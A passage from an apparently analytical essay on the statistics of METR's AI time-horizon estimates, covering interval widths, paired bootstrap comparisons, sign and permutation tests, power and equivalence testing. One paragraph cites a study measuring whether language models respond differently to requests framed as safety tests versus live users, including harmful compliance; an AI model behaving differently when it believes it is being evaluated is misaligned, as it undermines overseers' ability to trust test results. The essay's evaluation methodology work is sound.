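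The interval's full width shrank from 3.5 doublings to 2.1, or 60% of what it was. By the square-root rule, increasing the total number of tasks from 170 to 228 would have reduced it to 86%, and increasing the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 would have reduced it to 67%. The second figure is much closer to the actual 60%, so METR seems to have gained most of the precision from the additional long tasks.

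The small change in the estimate supports the original figure less than it appears to. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, notes that the two suites share 155 tasks and their published data share 1,707 runs, so the second estimate is not an independent replication. METR also thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, in which case the two suites measure slightly different things.

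The interval also doesn't account for errors in the human times. For 26 of the 31 long tasks, METR has only estimates of how long a person takes, and the bootstrap treats them as exact. If METR overestimated most of them, every redraw would overstate the horizon of a model near the end of the suite.

### Mythos Preview at the end of the suite

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already calls TH1.1 "nearly saturated". After correcting the fitting mistake in March, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. Lee gives its interval as 5 to 66 hours, which is even wider in relative terms than Opus 4.5's interval on the old suite.

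On May 8, 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. It had tested an early version during a limited period in March. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so METR calls measurements in this range "unstable" and gives no exact estimates there.

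"At least 16 hours" means that METR's estimate lies at or beyond the point where METR stops trusting the exact number. It is not a guaranteed minimum. The lower limit of the interval is 8.5 hours, so the data are quite compatible with a true horizon of ten hours.

The upper limit of 55 hours is nearly twice the length of the longest task, so it depends on extending the fitted curve to lengths at which METR has no results. As Nguyen and Fithian argue, there is no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising with human time at the same rate beyond the current tasks. Tasks of 50 hours might be only slightly harder for an AI than tasks of 25 hours, or much harder, and the bootstrap can't account for this uncertainty.

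METR draws the line at about 16 hours because its suite has no tasks long enough to bracket such a horizon well. An agent with a 16-hour horizon and Opus 4.5's slope would still succeed in 20% of its runs on tasks of about 170 hours, roughly a working month. METR's longest tasks take less than 32 hours. The agent would succeed about 40% of the time at that length, so METR would observe little of the decline in its success rate below 50%.

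When models' horizons are longer than the longest tasks in the suite, large differences in horizon produce small differences in score. If two agents with horizons of 40 and 80 hours, both with a slope of 0.4, attempted five 20-hour tasks, the first would pass three on average and the second about three and a half, so doubling the horizon adds less than half a pass. The other 26 tasks of eight hours or more would add roughly two passes to the gap. But the chance selection of tasks can shift an agent's total on the 31 long tasks by two or three passes, so METR could easily mistake one agent for the other.

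METR still thinks the suite could distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones. That seems right, because a model that passed nearly all 31 long tasks would clearly be stronger than one that passed half. METR could not estimate how much stronger, because if an agent passed every task, a longer time horizon would always fit the results better. METR therefore warns against using values in this range for precise comparisons or for extrapolating the trend.

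*The Customer Is the Builder*, a later paper, follows this advice by leaving out models with estimated horizons above 16 hours when it fits its own trend to METR's data. This removes the least reliable values, but it should also make progress near the limit look slightly slower than it is. If two models both have a true horizon of 15 hours, and one is overestimated at more than 16 hours while the other is underestimated, the rule drops only the overestimated one.

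### More runs or more tasks

The simplest response to a wide interval would be to run the agent again on the tasks METR already has. METR did something close to this when it moved its tests from Vivaria to Inspect and reran Opus 4.5 on the old TH1 tasks. The estimated horizon was 270 minutes instead of 289, and the interval was 106 to 1,258 minutes, almost the same as the 104 to 1,285 minutes that METR computed for the Vivaria runs. Rerunning the agent changed the interval very little, while switching to the new suite, TH1.1, lowered its upper end by nearly nine hours.

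On the five longest tasks, too, extra runs would gain METR almost nothing. If an agent's results on them were as mixed as GPT-5's near its horizon, six runs per task would measure its success rate to within about 37 percentage points either way. Unlimited runs would reduce that margin of error to 36 points, while adding five more tasks with six runs each would reduce it to 26. These margins are approximate because there are so few tasks. Because extra runs at a task add so little information, Nguyen and Fithian give them less weight in one of their statistical models.

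New long tasks take a lot of skilled work to add, though. METR typically has about four people attempt a task. If it wrote twenty new 30-hour tasks and everyone succeeded, the timing alone would take 2,400 hours, nearly as much as all the timed attempts in the 2025 study. In practice many people fail, and their hours don't produce a usable time. This probably explains why METR has measured so few of its long tasks.

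METR's way of choosing tasks also limits how long a suite stays useful. One of the 2025 study's main authors, writing for METR, says that developers mostly create tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage in one to two years. If time horizons double every 207 days, they double about 3.5 times in two years. At the rate METR estimated from TH1.1 for models since 2023, one doubling every 131 days, the same growth takes about 15 months.

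According to Nguyen and Fithian, Mythos Preview was the last model on the chart before METR introduced far longer tasks in November 2026. The shortage of long tasks mattered less for judging which of the models METR had already tested was better. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, for example, had attempted the same few long tasks.

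## GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5: testing whether the newer model is better

On its enlarged suite of January 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes and that of GPT-5, which is a few months older, at 214 minutes. Opus 4.5 was therefore ahead by 50%, or 0.58 of a doubling. But its 95% interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes and GPT-5's from 117 to 480, so any horizon between 170 and 480 minutes lies inside both. (Both estimates predate METR's March correction.)

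Such an overlap doesn't establish that the data cannot separate the two models, though readers of METR's chart often assume it does. The data may well be unable to separate GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

### What an overlap leaves open

Suppose two models have unrelated errors and each horizon has a standard error of half a doubling. Each 95% interval extends 0.98 doublings either way, so the intervals overlap until the estimates are 1.96 doublings apart, a ratio of 3.9. But the difference is already significant at 1.96 × √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 1.39 doublings, a ratio of 2.6. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a significant difference, because both estimates are less likely to be far off at once, in opposite directions, than either is to be far off alone.

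If two models' intervals don't overlap, that is enough to show which model is better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes on the same suite, with an interval from 32 to 106 minutes, and GPT-5's interval starts above that. GPT-5's horizon is 1.83 doublings longer. The p-value for this difference would be below 1% even if the errors in the two estimates were unrelated.

The gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 is less than a third as large. It can only be significant if the two estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction.

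### The error of a difference

Let *A* and *B* be the base-2 logarithms of the two estimated horizons, and let *e*_A and *e*_B be their errors. The error of the difference *A* − *B* is *e*_A − *e*_B, and its square is

(*e*_A − *e*_B)² = *e*_A² + *e*_B² − 2*e*_A*e*_B.

If the estimates are right on average, the average of a squared error over many samples of tasks is the variance, which is the square of the standard error. The average of the product *e*_A*e*_B is the covariance. Averaging both sides therefore gives

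Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*).

The covariance is positive if a sample of tasks that makes the estimate for one model too high tends to make the estimate for the other too high as well. It equals ρ × SE(*A*) × SE(*B*), where SE is the standard error and ρ, which lies between −1 and 1, is the correlation between the errors.

A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so dividing the width of each METR interval by 3.92 gives the standard error. GPT-5's interval spans log₂(480/117) = 2.04 doublings, so its standard error is 0.52 doublings. Opus 4.5's interval spans 2.10 doublings, so its standard error is 0.54. The standard error of the difference also depends on the correlation between the two estimates, which is unknown, so the table shows results for several values. Each z-score is the gap of 0.58 doublings between the models divided by the standard error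 of the difference. A z-score above 1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 5%.

| Correlation of the errors | Standard error of the gap | z-score | p-value | 95% interval for the ratio of the horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.54 to 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.10 | 0.27 | 0.73 to 3.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.74 | 0.08 | 0.95 to 2.4 |
| 0.84 | 0.30 | 1.96 | 0.05 | 1.0 to 2.2 |

This arithmetic is approximate because METR's intervals are lopsided. Opus 4.5's lower margin and GPT-5's upper margin matter most here. Using only those two changes the first z-score from 0.78 to 0.77, so the lopsidedness makes little difference.

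The gap is significant only if the correlation between the two models' errors is at least about 0.84. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40 between different models' results after allowing for task length. If the errors correlated only that much, the z-score would be 1.0. But that average includes models of very different ability, and the results of two strong models released a few months apart are probably more correlated.

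Random variation between runs limits how strongly two models' measured success rates can correlate. Suppose two models had the same probability of success on every task and, like GPT-5, always passed a third of the tasks, always failed a third and had a 50% chance on the rest. With eight runs per task, their measured success rates would correlate at only 0.94. A correlation of 0.84 would therefore require almost the same tasks to be hard for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which come from different companies. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the gap is not significant.

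The gap would depend on the tasks even if the correlation were strong. It was 1.07 doublings on the old suite and is 0.58 on the new one, although the two suites share 155 tasks.

### The paired bootstrap

The published intervals can't be used to calculate the correlation, because METR runs the bootstrap independently for each model, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A redraw for GPT-5 might contain many hard cybersecurity tasks while the corresponding redraw for Opus 4.5 contains few.

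A paired bootstrap follows the steps of METR's hierarchical bootstrap but uses one list of tasks for both models:

1. Redraw the families and the tasks within them, and use the resulting list for both models.
2. Redraw the runs at each task separately for each model, because no run by one model corresponds to any particular run by the other.
3. Recompute the weights, fit a new curve to each model's results and record the difference log₂ *h*_new − log₂ *h*_old.
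4. Repeat until there are 10,000 differences, sort them, and discard the lowest and the highest 2.5%.

The range of the remaining differences is the 95% confidence interval for the gap in doublings. If the whole interval is above zero, the newer model has a significantly longer horizon. Raising 2 to the power of each limit gives a confidence interval for the ratio of the horizons.

Three hypothetical redraws show what pairing achieves.

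| Tasks in the redraw | Older model's horizon | Newer model's horizon | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually hard | 120 min | 190 min | 0.66 |
| Typical | 210 min | 330 min | 0.65 |
| Unusually easy | 400 min | 560 min | 0.49 |

Each model's horizon varies by a factor of about three, but the gap between them hardly changes. If the tasks were redrawn separately for each model, an analyst might compare 190 minutes for the newer model with 400 for the older one and record a gap of −1.07 doublings, or compare 560 with 120 and record 2.22. Most of the spread in the gap would then come from differences between the two lists of tasks.

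Some redraws produce a curve that never falls to 50%, so the horizon is infinite. If only the newer model's horizon is infinite, the gap is also infinite and belongs at the top of the sorted list. Dropping these redraws would remove the ones most favourable to the newer model. If both horizons are infinite in the same redraw, the gap is undefined, and the analyst needs a rule fixed in advance, such as comparing predicted success rates on eight-hour tasks. Infinite horizons should be rare for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on the enlarged suite, since both models' upper limits are well within the range of task lengths.

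Pairing also removes part of an error that the bootstrap doesn't account for. If METR overestimated how long a long task takes humans, both models get credit for a longer task than they attempted, and some of the error cancels in the ratio of their time horizons.

Anyone can run this comparison, because METR has published its analysis code and the runs from both task suites, which are in the repository eval-analysis-public. The tables in METR's January announcement list each model's horizon with an interval, but give no interval for the ratio of any two horizons. Outsiders have used the data for other questions. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, found that four reasonable statistical models of progress fit the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. It also notes that its intervals are too narrow because it treats the human times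 as exact.

### From redraws to a p-value

The redraws also give a p-value, which is twice the share in which the newer model is level with or behind the older one. If that share is 4.1% of 10,000 redraws, the p-value is 8.2%, which is what the normal approximation gives for a correlation of 0.8.

The doubling comes from the link between p-values and confidence intervals, which cut redraws off both ends. A 95% interval cuts off 2.5% at each end. An interval that just touches zero cuts off 4.1% at each end, so it keeps 91.8% of the redraws, and the p-value is the remaining 8.2%.

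Another method comes closer to the definition of a p-value. The redraws scatter around the observed gap, but under the null hypothesis the gaps would scatter around zero. This method therefore shifts all the redraws so that they centre on zero, then counts the share at least as far from zero as the observed gap. The two methods agree if the redraws are symmetric, but they can disagree for models whose horizons are near the end of a task suite, because those redraws are very lopsided.

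The disagreement can be large. In an experiment on a different subject, *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) compared how language models respond to a request presented as a safety test, as a message from a live user or with no context. Burnat and Davidson had only 20 requests, each in all three versions, and redrew whole requests. For one comparison between two models, 99.5% of the redraws had the same sign as the original result, which by the doubling rule implies a p-value of about 1%. But when they divided each redrawn result by its own standard error, a common refinement, the p-value was 18%. They attribute the gap to the rarity of the outcome, harmful compliance, which makes the standard errors unreliable. For one of the two models, more than half of the harmful responses came from a single request.

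METR's suite has about 80 task families of 1 to 20 tasks each, but far fewer than 80 can separate two strong models. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both pass nearly every short task, and a family in which both models pass everything provides almost no evidence about which is better.

When few families are informative, a bootstrap gives p-values that are too small. In an extreme case, a suite has five families and the newer model does better in all five. It then does better in every redraw too, so the bootstrap p-value is zero. But if the models were equally good and each family were a coin toss, one or the other would win all five 1 time in 16. The bootstrap redraws only from the families in the sample, so it can't include any that the older model won.

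### Eight families, five p-values

Other tests make different assumptions about this problem. To compare them, suppose two models attempt eight task families of equal size. In each family, take the newer model's success rate minus the older model's, in percentage points:

+50, +40, +30, +20, +10, −10, 0, 0.

The newer model wins five families, loses one and ties two. On average it is 17.5 points ahead.

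**The sign test** counts only wins and losses, so it drops the two ties, leaving six families. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any one of the six. The probability that a given model wins at least five would then be (6 + 1)/64, or 11%. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p = 0.22. The test is very robust to outliers, since one freak result can't count for more than one win, but it treats a lead of 50 points the same as a lead of 10.

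**The sign-flip permutation test** also uses the sizes of the differences. If the models were equally good, their names would be interchangeable, so each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. The six nonzero differences have 2⁶ = 64 possible sign patterns. The observed differences add up to 140 points, and only three patterns total 140 or more: the observed one, the one with the signs of the two 10-point differences swapped, and the one with all six positive. Another three total −140 or less, so the p-value is 6/64, or 0.09.

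The sign-flip test assumes that, if two models are equally good, a win of a given size is as likely as a loss of that size. It makes no other assumption about the shape of the distribution, and its p-value can't be zero. With six informative families, even six wins would give p = 2/64, or about 0.03.

**The paired t-test** divides the average difference by its standard error, which here gives 17.5/7.5 = 2.33. With eight families, p = 0.052. The test accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the standard error from only eight values, but it assumes that the differences roughly follow a normal distribution.

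**Paired clustered standard errors** are the method in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide for people who test language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, takes the difference *d* between the two models on every task, subtracts the average difference *d̄*, adds up the results within each family, and squares the family totals:

SE = (1/*n*) √( Σ_families ( Σ_tasks (*d* − *d̄*) )² ), where *n* is the number of tasks.

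The standard error is larger when the tasks in a family deviate in the same direction, because their deviations add up to a large family total, which is then squared. Deviations in random directions mostly cancel. For the eight families above, the standard error is 7.0 points and the z-score is 2.49, which gives p = 0.013 under the normal distribution.

**The bootstrap**, redrawing the eight families and recording the average difference, gives zero or less in 0.5% of redraws, so p = 0.010.

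| Method | p-value |
|---|---|
| Sign test | 0.22 |
| Sign-flip permutation test | 0.09 |
| Paired t-test | 0.05 |
| Paired clustered standard errors | 0.013 |
| Bootstrap over families | 0.010 |

Depending on the method, the same eight numbers give either almost no evidence or a clearly significant result. The two smallest p-values come from methods that are accurate only when there are many families. The last four methods would usually agree closely if there were eighty informative families, but with eight, the sign flip is the safest method that still uses all the information.

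An analyst can apply the same idea to time horizons by choosing families at random, swapping all of the two models' results within them, refitting both curves and recording the gap. After 10,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share of gaps at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. For a comparison like Opus 4.5 against GPT-5, it would make sense to take the p-value from this test and the interval from the paired bootstrap.

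### Tests on single tasks

McNemar's test is the usual choice when two systems each make one attempt at the same tasks. Suppose two models attempt 100 tasks. Both pass 50, both fail 30, the newer model alone passes 14, and the older model alone passes 6. McNemar's test ignores the 80 tasks on which they agree and calculates how likely 20 tosses of a fair coin are to split at least as unevenly as 14 to 6. The exact p-value is 0.12. The textbook approximation, which compares (14 − 6)²/20 = 3.2 with a chi-squared distribution, gives 0.07. An unpaired comparison of the two scores, 64% and 56%, gives p = 0.25, so pairing helps here too.

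This is the same sign test, applied to tasks instead of families. It treats the 20 tasks as independent. If ten of the newer model's 14 wins were crossword puzzles, the evidence would be closer to five wins against six than to 14 against six. The test also needs a single pass or failure from each model on each task. METR makes several runs per task, and reducing them to one result would hide the difference between a model that passes once and one that passes every time.

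When METR moved from Vivaria to Inspect, it compared the two using the same models and the old suite's tasks. The average score was higher under Vivaria on 51 tasks and higher under Inspect on 31. A sign test on these 82 tasks gives a p-value of about 4%, though only three of the differences on individual tasks were significant. The p-value is probably too low, because METR's tasks come in families and some of the 51 may be close variants of one another.

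Families matter more on some tests than on others. Miller calculated standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models on three sets of questions. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the unclustered one. On RACE-H, also a reading test, it was only 10% larger. An analyst who ignored clustering on a test like DROP would often mistake noise for a significant difference.

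Miller also recommends pairing whenever two models answer the same questions, and describes the gain as free. With a correlation of 0.5 and equal standard errors, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but the paper's own formula gives a half.) He considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated. A time horizon is a complicated estimate because it is the point where a fitted curve crosses 50%, not an average of scores. The tests on success rates above can establish that one model scores higher on a suite, but they don't give the ratio of two horizons.

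### Small samples and Bayesian methods

Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many tests of language models have too few questions for this approximation to hold. They generated 80,000 artificial sets of results with known true success rates and between 3 and 100 questions each, then counted how often the usual intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. With fewer questions they contained it less often, and bootstrap intervals had the same problem. When two models answered the same few questions, intervals from every non-Bayesian method contained the true value much less often than they should have.

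A Bayesian method starts from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each possible value is before the test, then uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. The posterior gives the probability that one model is better than the other, which is usually what people want to know and which a p-value does not provide.

For the eight families, suppose the newer model has an unknown chance of winning a family that isn't tied, and the prior treats every chance from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After five wins and one loss, the probability that this chance is above 50% is 94%. That seems much stronger than the sign test's p-value of 0.22, though both use the same six results. Part of the difference arises because the sign test counts lopsided results in both directions, and the rest comes from the prior.

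Bowyer and colleagues use such neutral priors throughout. Newer models are usually better, and a prior that reflected this would raise the 94%. But the answer to whether a particular new model is better would then depend partly on the assumption that it is.

Their simulations also favour the Bayesian methods somewhat, because the main results use data drawn from the same distributions that those methods assume. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the usual ones. But the simulations treat paired questions and clustered questions separately, with one answer per question. METR's data are both paired and clustered, with several runs per task, and METR fits a curve to them. The criticism of the bootstrap applies to METR's intervals, which may be somewhat too narrow, but the proposed remedy would need a larger statistical model.

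### Ahead at 50%, behind at 80%

All these tests depend on a definition of "better", because two models can rank in one order by their 50% horizons and in the opposite order by their 80% horizons. This happened in the figures METR had published by December 2025.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope β |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 162 min | 32 min | 0.59 |
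| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 27 min | 0.41 |

Opus 4.5's time horizon was 0.84 doublings longer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's at 50% success, but 0.25 doublings shorter at 80%. It was longer than GPT-5's by 1.08 doublings at 50% and 0.11 at 80%.

The reversal comes from the slopes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 for the models in its original study, which is close to those of the two OpenAI models. The curve of Opus 4.5 is flatter. Two curves with different slopes always cross once, at the human time *t* for which both predict the same success rate:

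log₂ *t* = (β_A log₂ *h*_A − β_B log₂ *h*_B) / (β_A − β_B).

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5, the curves cross at tasks that take humans about 46 minutes, where both predict 75% success. The curves predict higher success for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on shorter tasks and for Opus 4.5 on longer ones. Someone who needs a success rate above 75% would therefore choose GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, if they trusted the curves.

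There is good reason not to trust them that far, because a quarter of a doubling is small compared with the usual errors and the slopes are also uncertain. When METR predicted each model's results on task families left out of the fit, using a single slope for all models worked slightly better than using a separate slope for each. If all models had the same slope, their ranking would be the same at every success rate, and the reversal would be due to chance in which tasks were used.

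Each redraw in the paired bootstrap already produces two complete curves, so the analyst can record the gap at 80% as well as at 50%. But the analyst has to decide beforehand which gap counts, because choosing the more favourable one afterwards makes a false positive more likely.

### The dispute over METR's intervals

In April 2026, some critics of METR's chart argued that the intervals are too wide to distinguish models of obviously different ability. They pointed out that the intervals for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially, even though nearly everyone who used both models thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more capable. A METR researcher replied that the width comes largely from uncertainty about the task suite, so the differences between models are generally significant. The researcher added that METR may need a better way to present this uncertainty.

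The critics' inference is wrong as it stands, because intervals can overlap even when there is quite strong evidence of a difference. With METR's usual margins, they overlap until one horizon is about four times the other, but a twofold difference would be significant if the two horizon estimates had a correlation of 0.5.

But the published figures only partly support the reply. It is clearly right about models several years apart, and about pairs such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5. For a model and its closest rival, whether the reply is right depends on a correlation that METR has not reported.

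METR had been more cautious in January. Writing for METR, one of the 2025 study's main authors said that because models' results are correlated, the error bars for comparisons are "a bit smaller". He added that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the best previous one, 10% above it or 20% above it. If he meant a bit smaller than the error bars of a single model, the correlation would be only a little above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, with equal standard errors, the difference between two horizons has the same standard error as one horizon. The gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 would then be far from significant. For a 20% lead to be significant, the correlation would have to be about 0.97, which is more than two identical models would reach with eight runs per task in the example above.

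The critics have a stronger case about the most capable models. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, lies inside the one for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours. Pairing removes the error that comes from the choice of long tasks, but it can't make up for a shortage of tasks that either model fails.

In practice METR considers other evidence as well as the horizons. When it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and called the model an on-trend improvement over GPT-5. That horizon was only a quarter of a doubling longer than GPT-5's. Even if the errors in the two estimates had a correlation of 0.9, the z-score for the difference would be about 1. But METR also cited its staff's impressions of the model, its results on manually scored tasks and its gains on other benchmarks. Together, this separate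 evidence supports the judgement better than the two horizons do.

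## o3 and Claude Opus 4: how small a gain the tests can detect

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and 36 days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. In its January 2026 table, METR gives o3 a 50% horizon of 121 minutes (95% interval: 74 to 201) and Opus 4 a horizon of 101 minutes (58 to 170). o3 was also slightly ahead on the old suite, at 94 minutes to 86.

METR estimated in January that the time horizons of models released since 2023 double every 131 days. At that pace, 36 days of progress is 36/131, or about 0.27, of a doubling, which makes the horizon 21% longer. (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer evidence on progress.) The pace describes the leading models as a group, so Opus 4 needn't have been 0.27 doublings ahead of a rival company's model. But if METR's suite can't detect a gain of that size,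 it can't show whether a model released a month after another has kept up with the trend.

### A one-in-five chance

Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a stated size. It depends on how large the difference is compared with its standard error. METR's intervals imply standard errors of 0.368 doublings for o3 and 0.396 for Opus 4. METR has not reported how strongly the two errors correlate, so suppose the correlation is 0.8, which is fairly high. The standard error of the gap is then

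√(0.368² + 0.396² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.368 × 0.396) = 0.24 doublings.

A gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means 0.48 doublings. If the true gain is 0.27 doublings, the estimate reaches that threshold only when it is too high by about 0.2 doublings. This happens about 20% of the time, so the test would miss a gain of this size about four times out of five.

Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%, which requires a true gap of 2.80 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the threshold and 0.84 so that 80% of the estimates land beyond it. For a gain of 0.27 doublings, the standard error would have to fall from 0.24 to just under 0.10. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of independent task families, so METR would need about six times as many families. Nguyen and Fithian, who treat the family as the independent unit in their own paired intervals,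 count 79 in TH1.1, so METR would need roughly 500.

These power figures are calculated from METR's published intervals, using the normal approximation and an assumed correlation. METR did not calculate them, and they depend heavily on the correlation assumed.

| Correlation of the errors | Standard error of the gap | Power to detect 0.27 doublings | Families needed for 80% power | Gap detected with 80% power |
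|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 8% | 2,400 | 1.51 doublings |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 11% | 1,200 | 1.07 doublings |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 20% | 480 | 0.68 doublings |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 36% | 250 | 0.48 doublings |

The last column is the minimum detectable effect. With a correlation of 0.8, it corresponds to a 60% longer horizon, or about three months of progress. METR added GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to its chart within three weeks of each other.

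*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of AI systems that answer questions about videos, points out that a minimum detectable effect is not a significance threshold. Smaller effects can still be significant, but the test misses them more often. The audit also shows that the minimum varies between comparisons on the same benchmark, because a test can detect smaller gaps between systems that seldom disagree. For example, a gain of 3.0 points between systems that rarely disagreed was more informative than one of 3.5 points between systems that disagreed often.

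When power is low, reporting only significant gains also exaggerates their size. If the true gain is 0.27 doublings and only estimates above 0.48 are significant, the significant estimates average about 0.61, more than twice the true gain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to testing and running such agents, warns that many published benchmark comparisons can't support the distinctions their tables imply. METR's table has the same problem for models released a month apart.

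### What more runs can and can't reduce

Miller gives a formula for the number of independent questions, *n*, that a paired comparison needs:

*n* = (*z*_α/2 + *z*_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/*K*_A + σ_B²/*K*_B) / δ²

- δ is the true difference in average score that the test should detect.
- *z*_α/2 is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, and *z*_β is 0.84 for 80% power.
- ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' true success probabilities.
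- σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances between repeated runs of each model at the same question.
- *K*_A and *K*_B are the numbers of runs per question.

Halving δ quadruples *n*. In Miller's example, each model's exact success probability on every question is known, so the two run terms are zero, and ω² is 1/9. Detecting a gap of 3 percentage points then takes 969 questions. (If the models' scores correlate at 0.5, as Miller assumes, his definitions give ω² = 1/12, and about 730 questions are enough.) He concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions.

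An experiment on a music perception benchmark shows the same square-root rule. *Music I Care About* (2026) drew random subsets of questions to find the smallest gap that would be significant between every pair of models. The gap was 12 points with 75 questions and 6 points with 300.

More runs per question reduce only the terms divided by *K*. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, unlimited runs would lower it only to about 6.6 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

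Extra runs help more in a paired comparison than in an estimate for one model, because pairing cancels much of the variation between tasks but none of the variation between runs. Suppose two models' results are as mixed as GPT-5's were near its horizon, and each model gets six runs per task. The randomness of runs then accounts for only 8% of the variance in one model's score, but 38% of the variance in the gap between the models if their errors correlate at 0.8.

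Applying these shares to the gap between o3 and Opus 4 gives a rough idea of what METR could gain.

| Change to the test | Standard error of the gap | Power to detect 0.27 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None: 79 families, six runs per task | 0.24 | 20% |
| Four times as many runs per task | 0.20 | 27% |
| Unlimited runs per task | 0.19 | 30% |
| Four times as many families | 0.12 | 62% |

Quadrupling the task families takes the same number of AI attempts as quadrupling the runs, but it raises statistical power far more and costs far more. One of the 2025 study's main authors, writing for METR, says the team did the least work that would give a robust result, because tasks and human timings were so expensive. The team wanted to measure the long-run trend, which needs much less precision than ranking models released a month apart.

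METR would probably need far fewer than 480 families if it wrote only tasks between half an hour and eight hours long, a range where o3 and Opus 4 don't both pass nearly everything. Miller also gives a clustered version of his formula for tasks that come in families.

### No significant difference, but no equality either

Opus 4's estimated horizon is 0.26 doublings shorter than o3's. With a correlation of 0.8, the p-value is 0.28, so the difference is not significant. The two models may still differ, since the 95% interval for the ratio of Opus 4's horizon to o3's runs from 0.60 to 1.16. Opus 4's horizon could be anywhere from 40% shorter than o3's to 16% longer.

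Based on the trend, we would expect a gain of 21%, which lies just outside this interval but well inside the interval for a correlation of 0.5. The data are therefore weak evidence that Opus 4 fell short of the trend, and they provide very little evidence about which model is better.

It is easy to make the same mistake when the estimated difference is almost zero. *Which Past Matters?* (2026), a study of AI models that forecast share returns, compared two ways of choosing the training data over 22 months. In one comparison, the average gain was 0.008 percentage points on its measure of accuracy, and each method did better in about half of the months. But the interval ran from −0.413 to 0.489, so either method could be better, and the study is right not to call them equivalent.

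*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a paper on the long-term memory of language models, estimated that it would have needed 10 to 15 times as many cases to settle a null result it reported. The observed effect was 0.009, but with 172 cases the test could reliably detect only effects of about 0.033 or more. The data therefore fit "no effect" and "an effect too small to see" equally well.

To show that two models are practically equal, an analyst needs an equivalence test. It reverses the burden of proof:

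1. Before seeing the results, choose a margin so small that a difference within it would not matter.
2. Test the null hypothesis that the newer model is worse by at least the margin.
3. Test the null hypothesis that it is better by at least the margin.
4. Conclude that the models are equivalent only if both tests reject their null hypotheses.

If each test uses a 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests excludes 5% at one end.

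If the margin for o3 and Opus 4 is 0.27 doublings either way, the models count as equal when they are less than 36 days of progress apart. With a correlation of 0.8, the 90% interval for the gap runs from −0.66 to 0.14, which extends beyond the margin. Even identical estimates would have given an interval from −0.40 to 0.40, so no result on this suite could have shown that the models were equal by this standard. METR would need about 530 families to have an 80% chance of showing it if the models really were equal, slightly more than it would need to detect a difference of 0.27 doublings.

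Equivalence is easier to establish when it is practical to collect a lot of data. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional stories sway language models that approve or reject requests, and treated effects within 3 percentage points as negligible. With 20 repetitions per condition, the minimum detectable effect was 44 points, so a null result would have been uninformative. With all 14,618 decisions, it fell to 2.2 points, and the observed effect was 0.3 points. These figures imply a 90% interval of roughly −1.0 to 1.6 points, well within the margin, if the decisions are close to independent.

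### Many releases, many tests

At a 5% significance level, one test of two equally good models has a 5% chance of a false positive. METR's January table has 14 models, so comparing each release with the one before takes 13 tests. If all the models were equally good, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%, treating the tests as independent. Comparing every model with every other would take 91 tests and produce four or five false positives on average.

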